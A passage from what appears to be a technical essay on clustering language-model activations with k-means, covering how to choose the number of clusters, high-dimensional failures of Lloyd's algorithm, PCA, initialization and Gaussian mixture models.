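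Structure at several scales causes a different problem. In the earlier example, each activation combined one of 10 colours, one of 5 languages and one of 4 grammatical roles, with strengths 5, 2 and 1. The table below compares the average silhouette for this example with and without noise. The noise adds a vector of length 1 to each activation, at right angles to everything else.

| Grouping | K | Without noise | With noise |
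|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 10 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Colour and language | 50 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Colour, language and role | 200 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

All three groupings describe real structure with or without noise. However, the average silhouette is highest at 200 clusters without noise and at 10 with it, and choosing 10 misses the languages and roles. A high average shows that the groups at one scale are well separated, but a lower average at another K does not mean that the finer groups are artificial.

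The exact score also takes a lot of computation, because it requires the distance between every pair of activations. For a million activations, that takes about 120 times as much arithmetic as one pass of Lloyd's algorithm with K at 4,096. Rousseeuw suggests using distances to centroids instead, which takes much less computation.

### The gap statistic

Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed comparing the inertia with what k-means achieves on data that have no clusters. The researcher generates several artificial data sets of the same size, clusters each one, and computes

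$$\mathrm{Gap}(K) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log J^{*}_K\bigr] - \log J_K ,$$

where $J_K$ is the inertia of the real data and $J^{*}_K$ that of an artificial set. The usual rule picks the smallest K whose gap is at least $\mathrm{Gap}(K+1) - s_{K+1}$, where $s_{K+1}$ allows for random variation between the artificial sets. In simulations, Tibshirani and colleagues found that the gap statistic usually beat earlier methods. Unlike the silhouette, it can choose a single cluster.

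The result depends on what "no clusters" means. *Counting Clusters* (2011) describes two ways to generate data without clusters. One draws points evenly from the smallest box that contains the real data, and the other draws them from a box aligned with the real data's principal components. Activations could differ from points drawn from either box without forming clusters, for instance by lying near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the box.

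The figures for Gemma-2-2B show how the gap statistic could mislead. Between 1,000 and 32,000 clusters, the k-means error at layer 18 falls by 22%. For points spread evenly through a 2,304-dimensional cube, it would fall by less than 1%. The gap would therefore keep growing, and a researcher would probably choose the largest K tried. Replacing the cube with a box aligned with the principal components would narrow the difference if the sides matched the data's variation, but the box would still miss any curvature. A large gap would show that the activations don't fill the box evenly, but that doesn't mean they form K clusters.

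### The Bayesian information criterion

Pelleg and Moore (2000), in *X-Means*, built the choice of K into the algorithm, which tries out splits and scores them with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Hamerly and Elkan, in *Learning the k in k-means*, give the score as

$$\mathrm{BIC} = L - \frac{p}{2} \log n , \qquad p = K(d+1) ,$$

where $L$ is the log-likelihood of the data, $n$ is the number of activations and $d$ is the number of dimensions. The likelihood comes from a model in which every cluster is a round normal distribution. More clusters raise $L$, and the second term charges for the extra parameters, so the K with the highest score is supposed to balance fit against complexity.

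For large $n$, the condition for adding a cluster is simple. Reducing the inertia by a small fraction $\varepsilon$ raises $L$ by about $nd\varepsilon/2$, while the extra cluster costs about $(d/2)\log n$. The cluster therefore pays if

$$\varepsilon > \frac{\log n}{n} ,$$

which for a million activations is only 0.0014%. If inertia falls as $K^{-2/D}$, one more cluster reduces it by a fraction of about $2/(DK)$, so the BIC keeps adding clusters until K reaches about $2n / (D \log n)$. With $D$ at 28, that is about 5,000 clusters for a million activations and 44,000 for ten million. On data like this, the BIC's choice depends mainly on how much text the researcher collected.

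The problem is worse when clusters are not round, because choosing the number of clusters by BIC tends to split one long cluster into several round ones. Hamerly and Elkan ran X-means on 6,000 images of handwritten digits, which have ten true classes, after reducing them to 50 dimensions. X-means found 715 clusters, of which 369 contained a single image. Schubert reports that the original X-means formula appears to contain an error, which may account for some of the excess.

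Hamerly and Elkan's alternative, G-means, splits a cluster only if its members fail a test for a normal distribution along the line between the centers of the two proposed halves. It found 31 clusters in the digits. The test becomes more sensitive as clusters grow, and few large groups of activations are likely to be exactly normal, so G-means could keep splitting for a long time on millions of activations.

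### The criteria compared on toy data

Schubert also favours the variance ratio criterion, which divides the variance between clusters by the variance within them, adjusting both for K:

$$\mathrm{VRC}(K) = \frac{(J_1 - J_K)/(K-1)}{J_K/(n-K)} .$$

The table shows the K that several criteria gave on Schubert's toy data. The maximum K was 100 for the data with 25 groups and 25 for the rest.

| Criterion | Three separate groups | 25 groups, some touching | Evenly spread points | One normal distribution |
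|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 3 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Elbow (Kneedle) | 3 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Silhouette | 3 | 21 | 4 | 3 |
| Variance ratio | 3 | 25 | 20 | 4 |
| Gap statistic | 3 | 30 | 21 | 1 |
| BIC, original X-means formula | 3 | 100 | 25 | 1 |
| BIC, corrected formula | 3 | 25 | 1 | 1 |

When the data contain three separate groups, as textbook examples usually do, every criterion finds them. The silhouette chose 21 clusters because it merged blobs that touch, which is reasonable if touching blobs count as one cluster. The silhouette and the variance ratio cannot choose a single cluster because neither is defined for one. The corrected BIC was right every time, but these data fit its assumptions much better than activations do.

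The criteria would probably disagree even more on activations. If the Gemma-2-2B trend held all the way down to K = 1, the variance ratio would be highest at K = 2, the BIC would select about 5,000 clusters for a million activations, and the gap statistic, with a uniform distribution over a box as its reference, would select the largest K tried. All three results would come from the same smooth curve, in which no K stands out.

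### Agreement between repeated runs

Another approach is to choose a K that gives similar clusters on different samples of the activations. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes the general procedure. The researcher draws several random subsamples, clusters each one with every candidate K, and chooses the K whose clusterings differ least on average. One way to measure the difference between two clusterings is to match their cluster numbers as closely as possible, then take the share of activations whose labels still differ.

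The differences tend to grow with K even when the data contain no clusters, so many researchers divide them by the differences for shuffled or artificial data. Von Luxburg knew of no study that had thoroughly compared these corrections.

Stability can detect some cases where K is too large. Suppose the data form two well-separated groups and K is 3. Some runs will split one group and some will split the other, depending on where the centroids start. But stability can easily miss a K that is too small. If there are three groups and two are close together, k-means with K = 2 will merge those two every time, as *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) points out. The result is stable even though one of its clusters is mixed. With enough data, a version of k-means that always found the lowest inertia would become stable at any K, unless two different divisions tied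 for the lowest.

Tibshirani and Walther (2005), in *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength*, offer a version that is easier to interpret. They cluster a training set and a test set separately, then assign the test points to the nearest training centroids. For each test cluster, they compute the share of pairs that the training centroids also put together. The prediction strength is the lowest of these shares:

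$$\mathrm{ps}(K) = \min_{j} \; \frac{\text{pairs in test cluster } j \text{ that share a training centroid}}{\text{all pairs in test cluster } j} .$$

"Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength" recommends the largest K with a prediction strength of at least 0.8 or 0.9. To compute prediction strength, we cluster the training and test data separately, then find the share of pairs in each test cluster that the training centroids also put together. The lowest share is the prediction strength. If the training centroids divide a test cluster of 100 members into groups of 90 and 10, its share is 0.82, while an even division gives 0.49.

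The minimum makes sense for a handful of clusters, but with K in the thousands, one badly reproduced cluster determines the result. An average can hide such a cluster, since one cluster in 500 that splits differently each time barely changes the overall agreement. For activations, the individual shares are more useful than either summary. A cluster of closing brackets might reappear in every run, while the boundaries between twenty clusters of commas might move each time. Those moving boundaries would suggest that the divisions between the comma clusters are arbitrary, not that the commas are mixed with anything else.

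### What a larger K does to a mixed cluster

Raising K may separate the contents of a mixed cluster, but k-means will use the extra centroids wherever they reduce inertia most. Separating two groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ members whose means are a distance $\delta$ apart reduces inertia by

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1 + n_2}\, \delta^2 .$$

With a million activations and K at 500, the hypothetical cluster 137 would have about 2,000 members, including 900 commas. Halving a clean cluster of the same size, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, would reduce the sum of squared distances by about 1,270. Separating the commas in cluster 137 from the rest would reduce it by more if $\delta$, the distance between the two groups' means, is above 1.6. For a topic with only 20 members in the cluster, $\delta$ would have to be above 8. A moderate increase in K should therefore separate the large components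 of a mixed cluster first, but a small one may stay hidden until K is much larger.

Many of the new centroids will go to content that was already clean. If centroids follow the density of the data, as they roughly should in high dimension, and commas make up 5% of the text, commas will have about 25 clusters at K = 500 and about 205 at K = 4,096. Some of the new clusters may capture real differences, like the separate uses of "in" in the Qwen study, but others will be near-duplicates. The clustering can therefore become harder to read even as average purity rises, because someone interested in commas must find and compare 205 clusters instead of 25.

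How quickly this happens may depend on the model. Shafran and colleagues had a language model label samples of their regions as narrow or broad. As the number of regions rose from 1,000 to 32,000, the share of narrow ones increased for both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma's regions shifted towards single tokens, but most of Llama's still covered broad themes at 32,000. The mixture model that produced these regions started from k-means centroids, but the figures for k-means clusters could still differ.

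As K grows, clusters eventually have too few members to judge. With K at 32,000, a million activations give each cluster about 31 members on average, and many clusters will have fewer. If eight randomly chosen members all fit one description, up to 31% of the activations that would be assigned to that centroid could still not fit it, at 95% confidence. Assigning activations from more text to the existing centroids solves this and takes much less compute than clustering again. Another ten million activations would bring the average cluster to about 340 members.

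### Choosing K by the purpose of the map

No criterion identifies a correct K, so the researcher has to choose one that suits the purpose of the clustering. A survey that one person will read needs a few hundred clusters at most. A search for rare topics needs many more. As a rough guide, a topic that accounts for one activation in 10,000 is as large as an average cluster when K is 10,000. If the aim is to replace activations with centroids inside the model, readability hardly matters, and K can grow until the model's predictions are good enough or memory runs out.

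The following procedure turns this into a measurable choice:

1. Write down a condition that the map must meet. For a survey, it might be that at least 80% of new activations fall in clusters that a single description fits. For a known rare topic, it might be that most of its activations share a few clusters and make up most of their members.
2. Divide the documents into three sets, one for fitting the centroids, one for choosing K and one for a final check. Keep each document whole, because tokens from the same document resemble each other. Compute the mean, the outlier cutoff and any scaling from the fitting set alone.
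3. Run k-means with K at 64, 256, 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384, using several starting positions for each. Equal ratios suit structure at many scales better than equal steps do.
4. Assign the second set to the nearest centroids. For each K, record the error, the cluster sizes and how well each cluster reappears when the fitting set is split in half and clustered again.
5. Pick 100 activations at random from the second set and look up the cluster of each one. Apply the earlier test with a written description to each of these clusters, using neighbouring clusters for comparison. If the description fits a neighbour equally well, count the two as near-duplicates.
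6. Choose the smallest K that meets the condition, then test it once on the third set. The score on the second set will be slightly too high, because the researcher used it to pick the winner.

With 100 sampled activations, the standard error of the share in step 5 is at most 5 percentage points, so a three-point gap between two values of K is weak evidence of a real difference. In that case, it is better to use the smaller K or sample more activations.

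If the share of well-described clusters stops improving between K = 1,024 and K = 16,384, adding more centroids is unlikely to improve the clustering. The clusters may have the wrong shape, or the activations may belong to several groups at once. Methods that use a distance instead of K still require the researcher to choose a scale.

A researcher can also keep two or three maps, for example with K at 256 and 4,096, and record each activation's cluster in each map. The finer clusters will not nest inside the coarser ones, because k-means is run separately for each map. Splitting the coarse clusters would make them nest, but splitting each into the same number of parts, as the Qwen study did, ignores that some are more varied than others. If most of a mixed cluster's members go to three clean clusters in a separately fitted finer map, the coarse K was too small for that content. If they scatter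 over hundreds of clusters, they were probably leftovers.

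## What does high dimension do to k-means?

K-means relies on distances, which can still separate groups reliably in 512 dimensions even though the distances between random points are nearly all the same. The more serious problem is that Lloyd's algorithm can fail to correct wrong cluster assignments when the data are noisy and the clusters are small.

### Why distances become nearly equal

Suppose every coordinate of every point is an independent draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two points is then a sum of $d$ squared differences, each with a mean of 2 and a variance of 8. The sum has a mean of $2d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8d}$, so its relative spread is

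$$\frac{\sqrt{8d}}{2d} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{d}} .$$

For points whose coordinates are independent draws from the same Gaussian, the standard deviation of the squared distance between two points is 100% of its mean in 2 dimensions, 6% in the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M and 3% in the 2,304 of Gemma-2-2B. The percentage falls because the squared distance is a sum with one term per dimension, and large and small terms average out more as the number of terms grows. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) measures the contrast between near and typical distances and finds that it shrinks as dimensions are added. Adding more points raises the contrast, but only very slowly in high dimension.

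Now suppose the points form two groups whose centres are 16 apart. In 512 dimensions, the squared distance between two points averages 1,024 within a group and 1,280 across groups. The distances themselves differ by only about 12%, but the gap of 256 between the average squared distances is four times the standard deviation of squared distances within a group. *The Exploitation of Distance Distributions for Clustering* (2021) argues more generally that the usual argument about concentration does not apply when the distribution of distances has several peaks.

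K-means also benefits from comparing each point with centroids rather than with other points. The point's own noise affects its distance to every centroid, so most of it cancels in the comparison. If the centroids were the true centres of two groups $\delta$ standard deviations apart, k-means would misplace a share $\Phi(-\delta/2)$ of the points, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $\delta = 4$, that is 2.3% in any number of dimensions.

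Comparing individual points is much harder. *The Curse Revisited* (Vandaele, Kang and colleagues, 2021) derives the probability that noise preserves the order of two distances. By its formula, with $\delta = 4$ in 512 dimensions, a point is closer to a given member of its own group than to a given member of the other only 58% of the time. With $\delta = 16$, this rises to 99.8%. The paper also shows that neighbours stay informative if the difference between the true squared distances grows faster than $\sqrt{d}$, and become random if it grows more slowly.

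Averaging many points therefore gives a reliable reference point. But k-means computes its centroids from the same points it then assigns, which causes problems when each centroid averages only a few of them.

### Why Lloyd's algorithm can stop where it starts

Silva-Sánchez and Lederman proved that with enough noise and enough dimensions, almost every division of the points into two clusters is a fixed point of Lloyd's algorithm, so another round changes nothing. In *The Catastrophic Failure of the k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions* (2026), Lederman, Silva-Sánchez and colleagues extended the analysis and compared other algorithms. In this setting, Lloyd's algorithm returns the division it started with, even when other methods easily find the true groups.

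Both papers assume two true centres with random coordinates of variance $\tau^2$. Each point is one of these centres plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every dimension. K-means fails because each point pulls its own centroid towards itself.

The easiest mistake to correct is a single misplaced point. Suppose both clusters have $c$ members. The correct cluster contains only points from the misplaced point's true group, and the wrong one contains the misplaced point and $c-1$ points from the other group. Per dimension, the average squared distance from the misplaced point to the correct centroid is

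$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{c}\right),$$

which adds the point's own noise to the noise left in the centroid. The average squared distance to the wrong centroid is

$$2\tau^2\,\frac{(c-1)^2}{c^2} + \sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right).$$

The first term comes from the distance between the true centres. The second is smaller than $\sigma^2$ because the point's own noise is part of this centroid and partly cancels. The point tends to stay in the wrong cluster if the first expression is larger than the second, which simplifies to

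$$\sigma^2 > \tau^2\,\frac{(c-1)^2}{c} .$$

When there are many such groups, differences between their centres account for a share $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of the variance, so the condition is equivalent to a limit on that share.

| Members per cluster | A misplaced point tends to stay if σ² exceeds | Groups then account for less than |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.2 τ² | 19% of the variance |
| 10 | 8.1 τ² | 11% |
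| 1,000 | 998 τ² | 0.1% |

The condition compares averages, and a single point can deviate from them. Adding dimensions makes each point more likely to follow the average, so beyond the threshold it makes Lloyd's algorithm perform worse. It also makes the groups easier to separate. With $\sigma^2 = 8\tau^2$ and 512 dimensions, the true centres are typically about 11 noise standard deviations apart, so someone who knew the centres would misplace fewer than one point in 100 million.

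### Hartigan's correction

John Hartigan proposed a version of k-means in 1975 that considers one point at a time and calculates how moving it would change the inertia. Taking a point out of a cluster of $c$ members, at distance $D$ from its centroid, lowers the inertia by $\frac{c}{c-1}D^2$. Adding it to a cluster of $c'$ members, at distance $D'$, raises the inertia by $\frac{c'}{c'+1}D'^2$. Hartigan's algorithm moves the point if the decrease is larger than the increase. Lloyd's algorithm compares $D$ with $D'$ directly, without accounting for how the move would shift both centroids.

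For six-member clusters the two factors are 1.2 and 0.86, and for clusters of 1,000 they are almost exactly 1. When we apply them to the averages above, both noise terms become $\sigma^2$ and cancel, leaving only the distance between the true centres. The table below gives the chance that each algorithm moves the misplaced point to the correct cluster in one step, with six members per cluster and $\sigma^2 = 8\tau^2$.

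| Dimensions | Lloyd | Hartigan |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 57% |
| 10 | 36% | 68% |
| 512 | 0.5% | over 99.9% |

Lederman and colleagues proved that, with enough dimensions, Hartigan's algorithm has no incorrect fixed points in the two-group model. Nearly equal distances therefore can't explain why Lloyd's algorithm fails, since Hartigan's algorithm uses the same distances.

They also simulated 2, 5 and 10 groups of 20 points each, with 100 trials per setting. When noise and dimension were high, Lloyd's algorithm did worst, even with k-means++ initialization, and typically stopped after one round. Hartigan's algorithm performed about as well as spectral clustering, which groups points using the main eigenvectors of a table of their similarities. Hartigan's algorithm took about as long as Lloyd's, whereas spectral clustering becomes impractical for large datasets.

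The comparison on real data used photographs of faces and posts from internet newsgroups, with each post represented by its weighted word counts. Each algorithm ran 500 times, and the researchers kept the result with the lowest inertia. The scores are the normalised mutual information between the clusters and the true categories.

| Data | Points | Dimensions | K | Lloyd | Hartigan | Hartigan's inertia was lower by |
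|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 400 | 4,096 | 40 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 4.9% |
| Newsgroups | 200 | 5,000 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.1% |
| Newsgroups | 500 | 5,000 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.5% |
| Newsgroups | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.6% |

In the second row, Hartigan's algorithm doubled the score while lowering the inertia by only 0.1%. Two clusterings can therefore have almost the same inertia and group the points very differently. The newsgroup clusters averaged 100 members, so the problem can also affect larger clusters if the data are noisy enough.

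### Does this affect maps of activations?

The theorem does not cover maps of activations, because it requires the number of dimensions to grow roughly as the cube of the number of points. A million activations would need about $10^{18}$ dimensions. The proof's requirement may be stricter than necessary, but activation collections have far more points than dimensions.

A point's pull on its own centroid, however, depends on the size of its cluster rather than that of the collection. Sorting 100,000 activations into 16,384 clusters gives about six per cluster, so the six-member threshold applies. With a million activations and 4,096 clusters, the average cluster has 244 members and the threshold rises to $242\tau^2$, which activations are unlikely to reach. This is an inference from the one-point condition, and experiments on activations would have to confirm it.

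Whether a six-member cluster holds on to a misplaced activation depends on how far apart the groups are. If $r$ is the typical distance from an activation to the true centre of its group, and $\delta$ is now the distance between two true centres, the one-point condition becomes

$$\delta < r\,\frac{\sqrt{2c}}{c-1} .$$

For six members, the limit is $0.69r$. Commas and closing brackets are probably further apart than that relative to their spread, so Lloyd's algorithm should be able to separate them. Two clusters of commas might be closer together than the limit, and the starting positions would then largely decide which cluster each comma ended up in.

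Leftover activations could produce mixed clusters in the same way. If activations of equal length, all at right angles to each other, are divided at random into groups of six, the squared distance from each activation to its own centroid is 5/6 of its squared length, compared with 7/6 for any other centroid. Lloyd's algorithm would therefore leave any such division unchanged, although the members of each cluster have nothing in common. Hartigan's algorithm would not help, because moving any one activation to another cluster would not change the total squared distance to the centroids.

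A simple check is to apply Hartigan's rule once to every activation in a finished map and count how many would change clusters. The researcher can also fit the centroids on one set of activations and examine the clusters using another. The new activations have not pulled any centroid towards themselves, so they have no bias towards one cluster over another of the same size.

### How much variance can the centroids explain?

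High dimension also limits how well a fixed number of centroids can represent the data. A choice among 16,384 centroids carries 14 bits of information, because $2^{14}$ is 16,384. Spread over 512 dimensions, that is only 0.027 bits per dimension. Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression, gives the best possible result for a round normal distribution:

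$$\text{explained variance} \le 1 - K^{-2/d} .$$

With K at 16,384 and $d$ at 512, no placement of the centroids can explain more than 3.7% of the variance on average. Explaining half of it would take $2^{256}$ centroids.

The limit applies to new data. On the data used to fit the centroids, even a random division of 100,000 points into 16,384 clusters explains about 16% of the variance, because each centroid includes its own members' noise. A researcher who measures explained variance on the fitting data could mistake this 16% for structure.

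Measured values can be much higher. In stefanhex's shortform, the initial figure for k-means on Pythia-70M was above 72%, although a commenter pointed out that the calculation hadn't subtracted each dimension's mean, which inflates the result. A figure well above 3.7% on new data rules out a round normal distribution, but it doesn't show that the activations form separate groups, because their variance could be concentrated in a few directions instead.

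| Directions that share the variance equally | Most that 16,384 centroids can explain |
|---|---|
| 512 | 3.7% |
| 113 | 16% |
| 28 | 50% |
| 20 | 62% |

A single dominant direction has an even larger effect. In the middle layer of Pythia-70M, one direction holds 82% of the variance. If the remaining variance were spread evenly over the other directions and the activations followed a normal distribution, a few dozen centroids placed along the dominant direction could explain more than 80% of the variance, even though the data would contain no groups.

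Measurements of this unevenness vary. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) found that two directions hold 90% of the variance in the final layer of GPT-2 small, compared with 309 in Pythia-70M. It found no layer in Pythia-70M where a few directions dominated, but Delisle and Tan did. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) also reports a sharp collapse in the middle layers of Pythia models. Differences in text length may explain the conflict, since they change the share of first tokens.

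Training may not explain the high figures either. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates a comparable limit of 6.35% on the share of variance a sparse autoencoder could explain if the activations of an untrained Pythia-70M were normally distributed. In practice, its autoencoders explained about the same share in the trained and untrained models. The paper attributes this regularity to the distribution of tokens in the text given to both models.

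### Intrinsic dimension

Data in a 512-dimensional space may vary in far fewer than 512 directions around any one point. An ant on a crumpled sheet of paper can walk in only two dimensions, even though the crumpled paper fills three. The number of local directions is called the intrinsic dimension, and a low one helps explain why distance-based methods often work in high-dimensional spaces. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) suggests it as one reason why classifiers that copy the labels of the nearest points remain accurate in such spaces.

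Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, estimated it for six models using about 1,800 activations per layer. One of the methods, TwoNN, compares each activation's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$:

$$\hat{D} = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln(\rho_{i,2} / \rho_{i,1})} .$$

In more dimensions, the number of neighbours grows faster with distance, so the two distances are more alike and the estimate is higher. The highest estimate at any layer after the embeddings was between 19 and 22 in all six models (19 for GPT-2 small and 22 for Pythia-160M), although their activations had from 768 to 2,048 numbers.

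These estimates are rough. Quemy used the same method on GPT-2 small and never got a value above the low teens. Small samples also tend to make such estimates too low when the true dimension is high. Still, the estimates here are close to the effective dimension of 21 to 28 implied by the k-means errors for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, which came from a different calculation.

With an intrinsic dimension of about 20, squared distances between nearby activations should vary by roughly 30% rather than 6%. Each activation pulls its centroid toward itself, but this should keep fewer activations from switching clusters than the 512-dimensional example suggests. Halving the error would still take about 1,000 times as many centroids.

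### PCA before k-means

Keeping only the first few principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, can remove much of the noise before clustering. It also keeps most of the signal if the groups differ mainly in those directions.

In the earlier example with two groups, projecting the points onto the line through the two centres keeps the squared distance between the centres at about $1{,}024\tau^2$, but reduces the noise from a variance of $8\tau^2$ in each of 512 dimensions to $8\tau^2$ in one. A misplaced point is then far closer to the correct centroid, and Lloyd's algorithm moves it. Silva-Sánchez and Lederman observed this improvement in simulations with 40 points reduced to four dimensions. Just splitting the points by the sign of their first coordinate after PCA also recovered groups that Lloyd's algorithm missed.

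Vandaele and colleagues show a similar effect on real measurements of 1,770 genes in developing cells. When they connected each cell to its five nearest neighbours, many links ran between separate branches of development. After they reduced the data to two dimensions with PCA, the links followed the branches much better. PCA also made Aharoni and Goldberg's GPT-2 clusters much purer, as described earlier.

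PCA is risky because it keeps whatever varies most, whether or not the model uses it. Quemy tested this by measuring perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would make a model as uncertain as it is. Replacing the final-layer activations of GPT-2 small with their first 32 principal components, which hold 99% of the variance, raised its perplexity from 29 to 269. Removing the variation along the top two components, which hold 90% of the variance, barely raised it. In Pythia-70M, where the variance is much more evenly spread, keeping 32 components raised perplexity from 50 to 276.

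A rule such as "keep 99% of the variance" can therefore discard most of what the model uses to predict the next token. This matters less for k-means than for other uses of PCA, because ordinary k-means already gives low-variance directions little weight. However, a researcher looking for subtle distinctions should keep more components and remove outlying tokens before running PCA, so that those tokens don't take up the leading components.

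Inertia in the reduced space is lower partly because it leaves out the dropped directions, so a researcher comparing maps with and without PCA should compute the inertia of both in the original space, as Lederman and colleagues did. The intruder test described earlier and agreement between repeated runs can then show whether PCA made the clusters more coherent.

### Starting positions and restarts

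When Lloyd's algorithm corrects few mistakes, the starting centroids largely determine the result. Suppose there are K equally common groups and the researcher picks K activations at random as starting centroids. The chance that every group gets exactly one is

$$\frac{K!}{K^K} ,$$

which is 50% for two groups, 3.8% for five and 0.04% for ten. With hundreds of groups, about 37% of them get no starting centroid on average, while others get two or more. If the centroids can't move far enough to correct this, some clusters will combine unrelated groups even though K is large enough to separate them all.

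K-means++ improves the odds of a good start by favouring activations far from the centroids already chosen. In the simulations of Lederman and colleagues, it gave Lloyd's algorithm much better results than starting from a random division, but the advantage shrank as the number of groups grew. When noise makes all the distances nearly equal, k-means++ picks centroids almost at random. Hartigan's algorithm gave similar results from every kind of start.

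Restarts help only if some of the starts are good. On the newsgroup posts, the best of 500 runs of Lloyd's algorithm still did worse than Hartigan's. On a large map, 500 runs would also take a lot of computation, and none would be likely to place a centroid in every group. Using the same computation for more activations per cluster, or for a final round of Hartigan's algorithm, would probably be better.

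A researcher should still run k-means from several random seeds and record how many rounds each run takes. A run that stops after one or two rounds has probably changed its initial clusters little. If several runs have nearly equal inertia but group many activations differently, the researcher should treat only the clusters that recur as findings about the model. A mixed cluster that disappears under another seed was probably an accident of the starting positions. If it recurs, it needs another explanation, such as the shape of the groups or the choice of K.

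## Do mixture models with flexible shapes do better?

A Gaussian mixture lets clusters differ in size and shape, so it drops two of the assumptions that lead k-means to combine unrelated activations. With the same number of clusters, mixtures approximate language-model activations more closely than k-means does. No one appears to have tested whether their clusters are also purer.

### K-means as a special case

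A Gaussian mixture treats every activation as a random draw from one of K normal distributions, called components:

$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k) .$$

The weight $\pi_k$ is the share of activations that come from component $k$, the mean $\mu_k$ is the component's centre, and the covariance matrix $C_k$ describes how far its activations spread in each direction. Fitting the mixture means finding the parameter values that make the observed activations most probable.

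A mixture gives each activation a set of probabilities instead of a single label. The responsibility of component $k$ for an activation is the probability that the activation came from that component:

$$R_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k \, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j \, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_j, C_j)} .$$

Now suppose that all components have the same weight and the same round shape, with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Most of the formula cancels, which leaves

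$$R_k(x) = \frac{\exp\bigl(-\lVert x-\mu_k \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2\bigr)}{\sum_j \exp\bigl(-\lVert x-\mu_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2\bigr)} .$$

At one stage in the five-point example of Lloyd's algorithm, point C was at a squared distance of 9 from one centroid and 16 from the other. The nearer component's responsibility for C is 60% when $\sigma^2$ is 9, 97% when it is 1, and 99.9999% when it is 0.25. *Revisiting k-means* (2011) explains that the nearest component has all the responsibility in the limit as the variance shrinks to zero.

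Researchers usually fit mixtures by expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between computing the responsibilities and using them to re-estimate the components. In *MAD-Bayes*, Broderick, Kulis and Jordan (2012) note that EM becomes k-means in the same limit, and that the quantity EM minimises approaches the k-means objective. In *k-means as a variational EM approximation of Gaussian mixture models*, Lücke and Forster (2017) derive Lloyd's algorithm without shrinking the components. They keep round components of any size but restrict EM to the nearest one for each activation.

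Soft membership alone makes little difference in high dimensions. Suppose an activation in 512 dimensions is at squared distance $512\sigma^2$ from one mean, which is typical for a member of that component, and the squared distance to the next mean is 5% larger. The first component's responsibility is still about 360,000 times the second's. Most of the benefit of a mixture must therefore come from its weights and shapes.

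### What weights and shapes change

Mixture weights move the boundaries between components. If commas are 100 times as common as a rare token whose mean is 4 standard deviations away, and both components are round and equally wide, the boundary moves 1.15 standard deviations from the midpoint towards the rare token's mean. An activation halfway between the two means is therefore much more likely to be a comma.

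Letting components differ in shape can move the boundaries between them further. In the earlier example of nouns spread between 0 and 20 and closing brackets at 24, k-means put 242 of the 1,000 nouns in the bracket cluster. If the brackets have a standard deviation of 0.5 and each component has the variance of its own group, the boundary is at about 22.5, which is above all the nouns, so none are grouped with the brackets.

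Flexible shapes also help with elongated groups. K-means cut across two parallel strips, each 20 long and set 4 apart, because that gave the lowest inertia. Inertia adds up the variances in different directions, while the likelihood for equally weighted components depends on their product. The table compares the two measures for strips with a standard deviation of 0.5 across their width.

| Division | Variance along the strips | Variance across them | Sum | Product |
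|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster per strip | 33.3 | 0.25 | 33.6 | 8.3 |
| Cut across both strips | 8.3 | 4.25 | 12.6 | 35.4 |

K-means prefers the smaller sum and cuts the strips in half, while a mixture prefers the smaller product and keeps them whole.

Flexible shapes help rare topics less reliably. In the earlier example of 50,000 commas and two topics of 100 activations each, k-means merged the topics unless they were more than about 25 standard deviations apart. If the commas follow a normal distribution, a mixture gains nothing by splitting them, so it can give each topic its own component. At a separation of 25 standard deviations, covering both topics with one long component lowers the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the mixture assigns to the data, by about 370. Splitting the commas makes up for that loss if it raises the log-likelihood by an average of only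 about 0.007 per comma. Real commas are unlikely to follow a normal distribution that closely, so a mixture could still split frequent tokens and merge rare topics.

### The cost of full covariances

In $d$ dimensions, a covariance matrix has $d(d+1)/2$ separate entries. The table shows how many numbers each cluster or component needs, excluding its weight.

| Model | Dimensions | Centroid only | Mean and ten directions | Mean and full covariance |
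|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 512 | 5,632 | 131,840 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 2,304 | 25,344 | 2,657,664 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 45,056 | 8,394,752 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, 32,000 components with full covariances would take about 269 billion numbers, over 30 times as many as the language model itself contains.

Full covariance matrices would also need more data to estimate. A million activations from Pythia-70M give 4,096 clusters an average of 244 members each, and 244 points vary in at most 243 of the 512 dimensions. A component could keep getting flatter in the remaining dimensions, which would raise the likelihood without limit. A diagonal covariance matrix avoids most of this problem, but it lets a component stretch only along the coordinate axes, which have little meaning in the residual stream.

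### Mixtures of factor analysers

A mixture of factor analysers (MFA) lets each component stretch in a few directions of its own. Shafran and colleagues used ten per component. In their model, an activation arises in three steps:

1. Pick a component $k$ with probability $\pi_k$.
2. Draw a vector $z$ of ten independent numbers from the standard normal distribution.
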